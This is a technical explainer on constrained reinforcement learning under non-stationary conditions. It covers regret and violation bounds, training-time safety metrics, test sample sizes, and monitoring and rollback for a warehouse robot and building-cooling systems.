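Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that if the constraints may change arbitrarily, no learner can guarantee that its regret and its total constraint violation both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

The result depends on the *comparator*, the policy the learner is compared with. Here it is the best fixed policy in hindsight, meaning the one that would have earned the most among all fixed policies whose average cost over the T rounds is within budget. Choosing it requires knowing all T rounds in advance. It may also exceed the budget in many individual rounds, as long as lower costs in other rounds keep the average within budget.

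The proof uses a small game, which in the warehouse might look like this:

| | Dry floor | Oily floor |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | reward 1, cost 15 | reward 1, cost 35 |
| Drive slowly | reward 0, cost 15 | reward −1, cost 15 |

An opponent controls whether the floor is oily or dry. It keeps the floor oily until the robot has driven fast in at most 75% of rounds so far. It then keeps the floor dry until half of all rounds so far have been dry, and repeats the cycle.

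If the robot's share of fast rounds never falls to 75%, the floor stays oily and the average cost stays at 30 or more. The total violation then grows by about 5 per round forever.

If the share does fall to 75%, a dry spell follows. By the end of it, half of all rounds have been dry, so always driving fast would have earned 1 point per round at an average cost of exactly 25. Even if the robot drives fast throughout the dry spell, it has driven fast in at most seven-eighths of all rounds, so it is at least an eighth of a point per round behind. The opponent can repeat this indefinitely. Slowing down on oil was sensible because the robot could not know that enough dry rounds would follow to bring the average cost of always driving fast down to 25.

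*Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning* (2022) proves that the impossibility remains even if the learner sees the current reward and constraint before it acts, so better sensors would not solve the problem. The opponent needs to know only the learner's past choices, and the learner still does not know what will happen in later rounds.

### How much reward a learner can still secure

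Mannor and colleagues also worked out how much reward a learner can guarantee while keeping its average cost within budget. In the game above, it can guarantee an average of 1 minus the share of oily rounds. If half the rounds are oily, that is half a point per round, while the comparator earns 1. With a single constraint, no learner can guarantee more.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, measure the loss with a version of the two-world argument. Suppose that for the first half of the rounds in both worlds, a fast route earns 1 point and costs 50, while a slow route earns nothing and costs 15.

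- In the first world, the fast route then costs nothing and earns nothing. Taking it in every round would average exactly 25.
- In the second world, the fast route keeps costing 50, and the cost of the slow route rises to just under 25. A robot that overspent in the first half can hardly make up for it.

The robot cannot tell the two worlds apart before the halfway point, so it has to prepare for the second one. It can therefore take the fast route in at most 10/35, or about 29%, of the first-half rounds. If it is in the first world, it has earned at most about 29% of what the comparator earned.

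In general, the share is

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

where ρ is the safe policy's margin divided by the largest possible excess over the budget, here 10/25. This is the coin-toss rule in another form, and a largest possible cost of 100 gives the 12% from the first example. Bernasconi and colleagues also provide an algorithm that secures this share while its net violation grows more slowly than T. Some mixture of actions must keep the margin ρ in every round, though the algorithm does not need to know ρ.

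For CMDPs, *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) proves a guarantee of the same kind. The guaranteed share of reward is of order ρ/(ρ + H), where H is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is now the margin itself. With a margin of 10 and 100 steps, the share is about 9%, up to a constant factor. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues removed the margin from the violation bound, but the share of reward still depends on it.

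### Comparing with a policy that is safe in every round

The problem is easier if the comparator must stay within budget in every episode. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) make this requirement in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, and their algorithm achieves regret and positive violation of order √T, even if an opponent chooses the costs. It does not need to be given a safe policy in advance.

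This does not contradict Mannor and colleagues, because always driving fast no longer qualifies as a comparator in their game. The best policy that is safe on both floors drives fast at random half the time, which gives an expected cost of exactly 25 on oil. It earns half a point per round on a dry floor and nothing on oil. But one oily round in 10,000 is enough to disqualify always driving fast, so a robot could have low regret and still earn only about half as much as that policy would. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos et al., 2019) offers a compromise, the K-benchmark, which must meet the budget over shorter stretches of K rounds.

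Zhu and colleagues also assume that the dynamics never change and that, after each episode, the learner sees the cost of every action in every state, including those it did not try. The second assumption fails for a warehouse robot, which does not find out how many near-collisions it would have had in another aisle.

### Bounds that depend on the amount of change

Most warehouses do not face an opponent who changes the floor to defeat the robot. If conditions change only a little in total, a learner can do better. One measure of change is the *variation budget* B, which adds up the differences between successive episodes:

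$$B=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\max_{s,a}|\Delta r_{t,h}|+\max_{s,a}|\Delta c_{t,h}|+\max_{s,a}\|\Delta P_{t,h}\|_1\Big)$$

Here Δ is the change from episode t to the next in the reward r, the cost c or the transition probabilities P at step h.

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, use an algorithm that regularly discards its old data and starts again. Frequent restarts keep the data current but leave less of it to learn from. For finitely many states, with the right restart interval, regret and net violation are both of order

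$$T^{2/3}B^{1/3}$$

The comparator is the best safe policy for each episode, so it may change as conditions do. The result requires a known upper limit on B, which here also counts changes in the best policy, and a known margin that some policy achieves in every episode. If engineers instead know limits on how much the constraints and dynamics change within each period between restarts, the guarantee is weaker. Regret and net violation can then both be of order $T^{3/4}B^{1/3}$, or regret can stay at $T^{2/3}B^{1/3}$ while violation rises to $T^{5/6}B^{1/3}$.

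Dividing the bound for a known margin by T gives an average loss per round of $(B/T)^{1/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors and setting the maximum loss per round to 1. Over T = 10,000 rounds, or 200 days at 50 rounds a day, the bound allows an average loss of 10% of the maximum when B is 10 and 50% when B is 1,250. When B is 10,000, it allows 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that do not build a model of the environment. Their regret bound is of order $T^{4/5}B^{1/3}$ if B is known and $T^{8/9}B^{1/3}$ if it is not. With T = 10,000, these bounds stop guaranteeing anything at B ≈ 250 and B ≈ 22, respectively.

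They also prove zero violation, but only for the net total and only when T is large enough. For a problem the size of the earlier media player example, with 21 states and two actions, their condition for the known-B algorithm requires more than $10^{50}$ episodes.

### Brief disturbances and lasting changes

Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, measure change by its distance from a fixed set of costs:

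$$C=\min_{g}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\mathbb{E}[g_t]-g\|_1$$

Here $g_t$ lists the cost of every action in every state during episode t, and g is the single unchanging list that fits all the episodes best. They calculate the same quantity for rewards and use the larger of the two. The learner achieves regret and positive violation of order

$$\sqrt{T}+C$$

The comparator only has to be safe on average, as in the impossibility result. The two results are consistent because C can grow in proportion to T when conditions change arbitrarily.

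B and C can differ greatly for the same events. In the table, the cost of one action in one state changes by 1 during 10,000 rounds. The bounds again leave out constants, and B counts only changes in cost.

| Change | B | $T^{2/3}B^{1/3}$ | C | $\sqrt{T}+C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stretch of 100 unusual rounds | 2 | 585 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 unusual rounds, far apart | 200 | 2,714 | 100 | 200 |
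| One permanent change after 5,000 rounds | 1 | 464 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| A switch after every round | 9,999 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,100 |

C is the better measure for short disturbances, such as a few days of unusual traffic, and B is better for rare but lasting changes. The two bounds use different comparators, so the lower number is not always the stronger guarantee. With T = 10,000, the C bound no longer guarantees anything once C reaches 9,900.

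The constants make the violation bound uninformative much sooner. For the media player, even when C is zero, the bound exceeds 100,000, the highest total cost possible in 10,000 rounds of ten steps. The bound therefore describes how violation grows over very long periods, and a warehouse could not use it to plan its first year.

The theorem by Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues allows only rewards and costs to change. Their bound could cover a new rule about which aisles are dangerous, but not a resurfaced floor, because the transition probabilities change if the robot's brakes grip less well.

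The algorithm is also unsuitable for a robot that must remain safe while it learns. If the robot has tried an action n times, the algorithm widens that action's confidence interval by C/n + C/T, then uses the lowest cost in the interval. It may therefore run a policy that is probably over budget. The violation bound grows with the engineers' guess for C, but if they guess too low, the algorithm may exclude the best policy.

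When C is unknown, a master algorithm runs copies with guesses for C of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which makes 14 copies for T = 10,000. It chooses among them based on their rewards and estimated violations. This approach requires a known lower limit on the safety margin. A later version of the paper is titled *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs*.

### Results from 2026 for single-state problems

Some newer results apply to *bandits*, single-state problems in which the learner picks one action per round. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues count only changes in the constraints towards C, so rewards may change arbitrarily without weakening the bound. If the learner sees the outcome of every action after each round, its regret and positive violation are both of order √T + C.

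Their paper states the constants. For two actions, one constraint, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the positive violation is at most about

$$5{,}750+11.2\,C$$

The highest possible total is 10,000, so this bound becomes uninformative at C ≈ 380, which is less than 4% of the number of rounds. The regret bound is uninformative at T = 10,000 even if nothing changes, and would need more than 50,000 rounds to be informative.

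A robot usually sees only the outcome of the action it took. With this limited feedback, positive violation is still of order √T + C, but the regret bound rises to order √T + C√T. For T = 10,000, ignoring constants, the regret bound reaches T at C = 99 and is no longer informative.

The learner can reduce this regret by testing every action more often at the start. If it tries each action about $T^{3/4}$ times, or 1,000 times here, the regret is of order 1,000 + 10C. For C = 50, that is 1,500 instead of 5,100. But the learner makes these trials whether or not the action is safe. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm can avoid some extra regret when it sees only the outcomes of the actions it takes.

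Si Salem (2026), in *Bandits in Flux*, compares the learner with the best safe choice in each round. The net violation is of order √T, and the regret is of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{PT},\;V^{1/3}T^{2/3}\big\}$$

where P measures how much the best choice moves and V how much the rewards change. If the best action switches completely ten times, P is 20 and the bound is about 450 for T = 10,000. This matches the known lower limit on regret, apart from logarithms. The algorithm needs to know P and V, though a second version with weaker bounds does not. In both versions, one mixture of actions must be safe with a margin in every round.

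The impossibility results carry over to CMDPs, because a bandit is a CMDP with one state and one step. The guarantees are proved only for bandits, though Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues note that learners handle unknown constraints in essentially the same way in both settings, which makes an extension plausible. Treating every policy as a separate action would not work, because the violation bound for learners that see only their own outcomes multiplies C by the number of actions, and the media player has more than two million policies even if its choices never depend on the step.

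### The first round after a change

A bound on total violation does not limit the violation in any one round. With T = 10,000 and C = 100, the √T + C bound allows a total of about 200. A round with 100 near-collisions exceeds the budget by 75, so two such rounds would stay within the bound. A variation budget has the same weakness, because all the change it permits can happen in one night.

On the morning after the floor changes, the robot has data only from before the change, so it chooses the policy it would have chosen without the change, even if that policy is now unsafe. Faster learning helps only once the robot has collected some data on the changed floor.

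Ding and Lavaei acknowledge that guaranteeing little or no violation is difficult or impossible without knowing how conditions will change. They defend long-run totals with the example of an energy system, where a surplus in one period can offset a shortage in another. This defense does not apply to near-collisions, which cannot be offset in this way.

To protect the first round, engineers need a limit on how much a single change can do. For instance, they might know that no approved coating cuts the braking rate by more than a third, from 1.5 to 1 metre per second every second. They can then require every policy to be safe at the lower rate. Where the robot has 1.33 metres to stop, it would have to approach at no more than 1.63 metres per second instead of 2, even when the floor has its usual grip.

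## Testing and monitoring an extended policy

Theoretical guarantees depend on figures that engineers supply, such as the most that a new floor coating could reduce the robot's braking, and few of these guarantees carry over to neural networks. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the guarantees available for different families of methods and lists no built-in guarantee for reinforcement learning that does not model the dynamics. If the warehouse fine-tunes a policy with this kind of learning and has no certified filter or fallback, measurements are its only evidence that the robot is still safe.

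### Final, average and largest cost

The robot discussed earlier had average costs of 18, 60, 45, 30 and 24 over successive stages of training, with a budget of 25. A paper that reported only the final cost would make this run look safe. The mean cost over training is 35.4, which is over budget, but a run of 18, 60, 10, 10 and 10 would average 21.6 and look safe despite the violation in its second stage. Of the three measures, only the largest cost shows whether every policy stayed within budget.

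Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tracked four constrained methods throughout training in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots. On a task where a humanoid must walk without breaking a speed limit, all four methods ended within the budget of 25, but three had exceeded it during training, one of them by more than 25 on average. The fourth stayed within the budget throughout but barely learned the task.

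Their measure of violation during training is

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\{0,\;C(t)-d\}\,dt$$

where C(t) is the policy's measured cost at time t, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. The first run above scores 0.48, meaning that its average excess was 48% of the budget. This is a form of positive violation. The experiments in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* instead report net violation and count a negative total as zero, so the run with a stage at 60 and three at 10 would have none.

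Zhang and colleagues tested improved multiplier updates and reported both the share of training episodes that went over budget and the average excess in those episodes. Either figure can be misleading on its own. Suppose the budget is 25, and an update takes the robot from ten unsafe rounds in a hundred, each with a cost of 26, to one with a cost of 125. The share of unsafe rounds falls by 90%, but the total excess rises from 10 to 100.

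Some measures leave out the start of training. *CSPO* (2026) counts how often the average cost exceeds the limit and how long it takes to recover, but only after the first 30% of the training budget. That may be reasonable for an agent that learns from scratch, but it misses the first updates to an agent that starts out safe, when costs often jump.

Rewards are hard to compare when the task changes, such as when a blocked aisle makes every safe route longer. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) therefore counts the training episodes that reach the goal without a violation. This count remains comparable after such a change, but it has to appear beside the number of unsafe episodes, because a robot with 900 safe deliveries and 100 unsafe ones has the same count as a robot with 900 safe deliveries and no unsafe ones.

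A low violation figure also means little if the constraint was easy to satisfy. On two of the easiest tasks in CRAX, none of the four methods ever exceeded the limit, but an ordinary algorithm that ignored the constraint also ended within it. Running such an algorithm in simulation takes little effort and helps show whether a test is hard enough.

### What averages over episodes and seeds hide

The largest cost reported is usually an average too. For SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues report the largest of the 128-round averages measured during training. Averaging can hide single bad rounds, but noise can also make the largest average too high. Suppose every policy has a true average cost of 22 and single rounds have a standard deviation of 20. An average over 128 rounds has a standard error of about 1.8, so the largest of 100 such averages would typically be about 26. The robot would appear to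 have exceeded its budget even though every policy was safe.

In simulation, researchers can run extra rounds just to measure a policy, as Vignola and colleagues did at each stage of training. In a warehouse, those rounds would take place among people. The measured policy may also differ from the one that was learning. Tetteh and Fleming tested trained policies with random exploration switched off, which is right for a finished policy but gives little information about how safe the exploration itself is.

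Researchers also repeat training with different random seeds and average the results. If five runs end with costs of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60, the mean is 20, with a standard error of 10. A plot of the mean would lie below the budget, although one of the five runs ended far above it. SOOPER reports its race-car results as a mean and standard error over five runs. Plotting each run separately would show any that exceeded the budget and take little more space.

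Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on eight tasks to measure how much the number of seeds matters. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean. It shrank to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five. At ±22%, the interval around a measured cost of 20 runs from 15.6 to 24.4. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

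### How many rounds a test needs

Suppose a round can cost between 0 and 100, the budget is 25 and the new policy averages 15 in a test. The true average can exceed 25 only if the test result was more than 10 too low. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this. For n independent rounds with costs between 0 and w, the chance that the measured mean falls at least g below the true mean is at most

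$$e^{-2ng^2/w^2}$$

Setting this equal to the tolerated error δ gives

$$n=\frac{w^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2g^2}$$

With w = 100, g = 10 and δ = 0.05, the warehouse test takes 150 rounds. The gap g has the largest effect on this number. If the policy averages 20 instead of 15, g falls to 5 and the test takes 600 rounds.

A test covers only the policy that ran in it, so every update needs a new test. If 50 updates share the 5% error allowance equally, each gets 0.1%, and each test takes 346 rounds. That is 17,300 rounds in total, or almost a year at 50 rounds a day. Testing only every tenth update would reduce this to five tests of 231 rounds each, which take 23 days in total. The robot would then have to learn in a simulator or an empty aisle between tests.

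If a rare violation such as a collision occurs in a share p of rounds, the chance of seeing none in n rounds is $(1-p)^n$. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is just under 5%, so 300 rounds without a violation support a rate below about 1%. If one violation occurs, it takes about 475 rounds to support the same conclusion.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Test result | Rounds | Days at 50 rounds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
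| Average cost is at most 25 | Mean of 15 | 150 | 3 |
| Average cost is at most 25 | Mean of 20 | 600 | 12 |
| All of 50 policies average at most 25 | Mean of 15 for each | 17,300 | 346 |
| Fewer than 1% of rounds have a violation | None | 300 | 6 |
| Fewer than 1 round in 20,000 has a collision | None | 60,000 | 1,200 |

Methods that use the measured spread of costs need far fewer rounds, but they can fail when harm is rare. With a standard deviation of 20, the usual normal approximation would need only 11 rounds for the first claim. Suppose a policy costs 15 in 88% of rounds and 100 in the other 12%. Its true average of 25.2 is over budget. The chance that all 11 rounds cost 15 is about 25%, and the test would then measure an average of 15 with zero spread.

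Engineers also have to fix the number of rounds in advance. If they check after every round and stop as soon as the result looks good enough, the chance of approving an unsafe policy rises above 5%. The rounds must also represent normal operation, because engineers can learn little about a busy Monday from fifty rounds run on a quiet Sunday.

Physical robot trials are often much smaller. On one of the robot-arm tasks that Cao and colleagues used to test FOSP, the arm hit an obstacle in 10 of 20 trials before fine-tuning and 4 of 20 afterwards. The 95% intervals for the collision rate, 27–73% and 6–44%, overlap. This does not rule out a real improvement, but if fine-tuning had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 50% to 20%, researchers would need about 40 trials before fine-tuning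 and 40 after, and a 20% collision rate would still be unsafe.

### Testing before people are exposed

The first test rounds are risky because the robot has to run the new policy before anyone knows whether it meets the constraints. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes screening candidate policies for data-centre cooling in a digital twin, a simulator built to match a particular site. Engineers discard any candidate that breaks a temperature or power limit in simulation. Screening catches only errors that the simulator can represent.

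The next stage is often *shadow mode*, in which the new policy receives live sensor data and chooses actions, but the existing controller still runs the system. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for data-centre liquid cooling, recommends this before giving a policy limited, supervised control of non-critical equipment. Shadow mode shows which actions the policy would choose, but not what those actions would cause. If the new policy would have taken a corner faster, the log records its speed command but not whether the robot could have stopped for the person around the corner.

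*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman et al., 2026) describes a system for hotel cooling that combines shadow mode with nightly learning. At 2 a.m. each day, the system trains a candidate policy on the building's records and scores it on records from Sundays held out of training. The checks include how far the candidate departs from the existing valve control, whether its predicted long-term rewards match the records, and whether its larger departures are in a physically sensible direction. If the predictions are too far off, the system ignores every score that relies on them. It scores the exact file that it will install, so no conversion error can occur between testing and installation.

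In a replay of 60 days of records, an early version of the learner drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing valve positions. The replay exposed this failure without affecting any guests, and Ali and colleagues then added terms that keep each candidate close to the policy already in place.

### Warning signs and what they should trigger

A policy that passed its tests can still become unsafe because of a later update or a change in the warehouse. Restoring yesterday's policy undoes a bad update, but it does not help if the warehouse floor changed overnight, because that policy was trained on the old floor.

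| Warning sign | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Cost jumps after an update | The update | Restore the previous tested policy and stop learning |
| The fallback takes over more often | A riskier policy, or unfamiliar conditions | Stop learning and restore the previous policy; if the rate stays high, treat it as a change in conditions |
| Too many prediction errors fall outside the confidence range | Changed floor, brakes or sensors | Suspend all certificates based on the model and switch to a controller that is safe in the worst approved conditions |
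| Any collision with a person | Unknown | Stop the robot and keep its records |

Engineers should be ready to restore the old policy without waiting for proof that the new one is over budget. After 20 rounds, Hoeffding's inequality would show this with 95% confidence only if the new policy's measured mean exceeded 52 near-collisions per round. A quicker rule is to restore the old policy whenever the first ten rounds after an update average more than 25. If single rounds have a standard deviation of 20, this rule would wrongly reject a policy with a true average of 15 about 6% of the time. It would almost always reject one with a true average of 45, but only after about 450 near-collisions.

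The warehouse needs to know how often the fallback normally takes over so it can spot a change. Suppose the fallback takes over in 4% of rounds, or about twice a day. If takeovers are independent, seven or more in a day would happen by chance only about once in nine months, so seven is a reasonable alarm level. A slow rise from two to four a day would not trigger the alarm, so the warehouse should also check weekly totals.

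A prediction range designed to contain 95% of outcomes should miss about five times in a 100-step round. If misses were independent, fifteen in one round would occur by chance in fewer than one round in 4,000. In practice, misses tend to cluster, such as when a sensor is dirty, so engineers should set the threshold from the robot's own records. If the robot repeatedly takes longer to stop than predicted, it should slow down at once, even if the total number of misses is normal. It can then collect new data at low speed, and engineers can rebuild the confidence set before the robot returns to normal operation.

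The hotel system automates part of this process. A cooling unit can leave shadow mode after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or if an operator approves it. It returns to shadow mode automatically when its measured rate reaches 60%. The gap between the two thresholds keeps small fluctuations from switching a unit back and forth. These limits might suit hotel cooling, where a violation means discomfort, but they would be far too loose for near-collisions. Separate rules limit how fast a valve can move, and learning cannot change them.

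Engineers can quickly restore an old policy in this system by copying the earlier file back. With a method such as SOOPER, they would also have to restore the cost estimates that determine when the fallback takes over. The monitoring software also needs testing. Tests of the hotel system showed that 78 of 104 units reported being under active control while the software was still withholding their commands.

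### Evidence from real buildings

Some of the best-documented field tests involve heating and cooling. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) let an agent control the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana for a month in early 2025. The agent first learned to imitate the existing controller, then updated itself every midnight. It faced a fixed penalty for departing from the occupants' chosen temperatures but had no comfort budget.

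After adjusting for the weather, Mulayim and colleagues found that the agent used 20.9% less energy than an ordinary thermostat, with a 95% interval of 2.6% to 38.4%. But the agent kept the house at 18.3 °C on average, while the occupants' settings averaged 19.5 °C. After the researchers removed the effect of the cooler rooms, the saving fell to 8.0%. A standard formula predicted that 13.5% of people would be dissatisfied with the temperatures under the agent, compared with 7.3% under the thermostat. Practitioners usually accept 10%.

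The occupants complained three times, the first time on the agent's second day. The other two times, the house was at the 18 °C they had requested for that time, so a monitor that compared the temperature with the setting would have recorded no violation. The agent's model also had an error that a simple check could have caught. Its estimate of the area through which sunlight warms the house became negative, which implied that sunshine cools the house.

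Such trials are rare. Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning in homes, lasting 43 days in total. Three of the tested agents had trained in a simulator.

The larger commercial trials provide less evidence about learning during operation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments with the building-equipment company Trane Technologies that cut cooling energy use by 9% on a university campus and 13% in a mixed-use building. That agent trained offline because exploring in a live building is expensive and unsafe. The survey does not count Google's data-centre cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that its controller used the method. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise concludes that evidence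 from deployment has lagged behind algorithm development.

The hotel system has the most complete mechanisms for promoting and withdrawing policies, but its learned controllers have run only in shadow mode. An earlier, frozen policy has been making recommendations for 104 units since September 2026, and the system has not used any of them to move a valve. Ali and colleagues say they have no measured comfort or energy results for the agent in a real building.

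The physical evidence for robots comes mostly from short laboratory experiments, such as those with race cars and robot arms. There seems to be no public record from warehouses, factories or chemical plants of how often an agent in regular service broke a stated cost limit while it kept learning.
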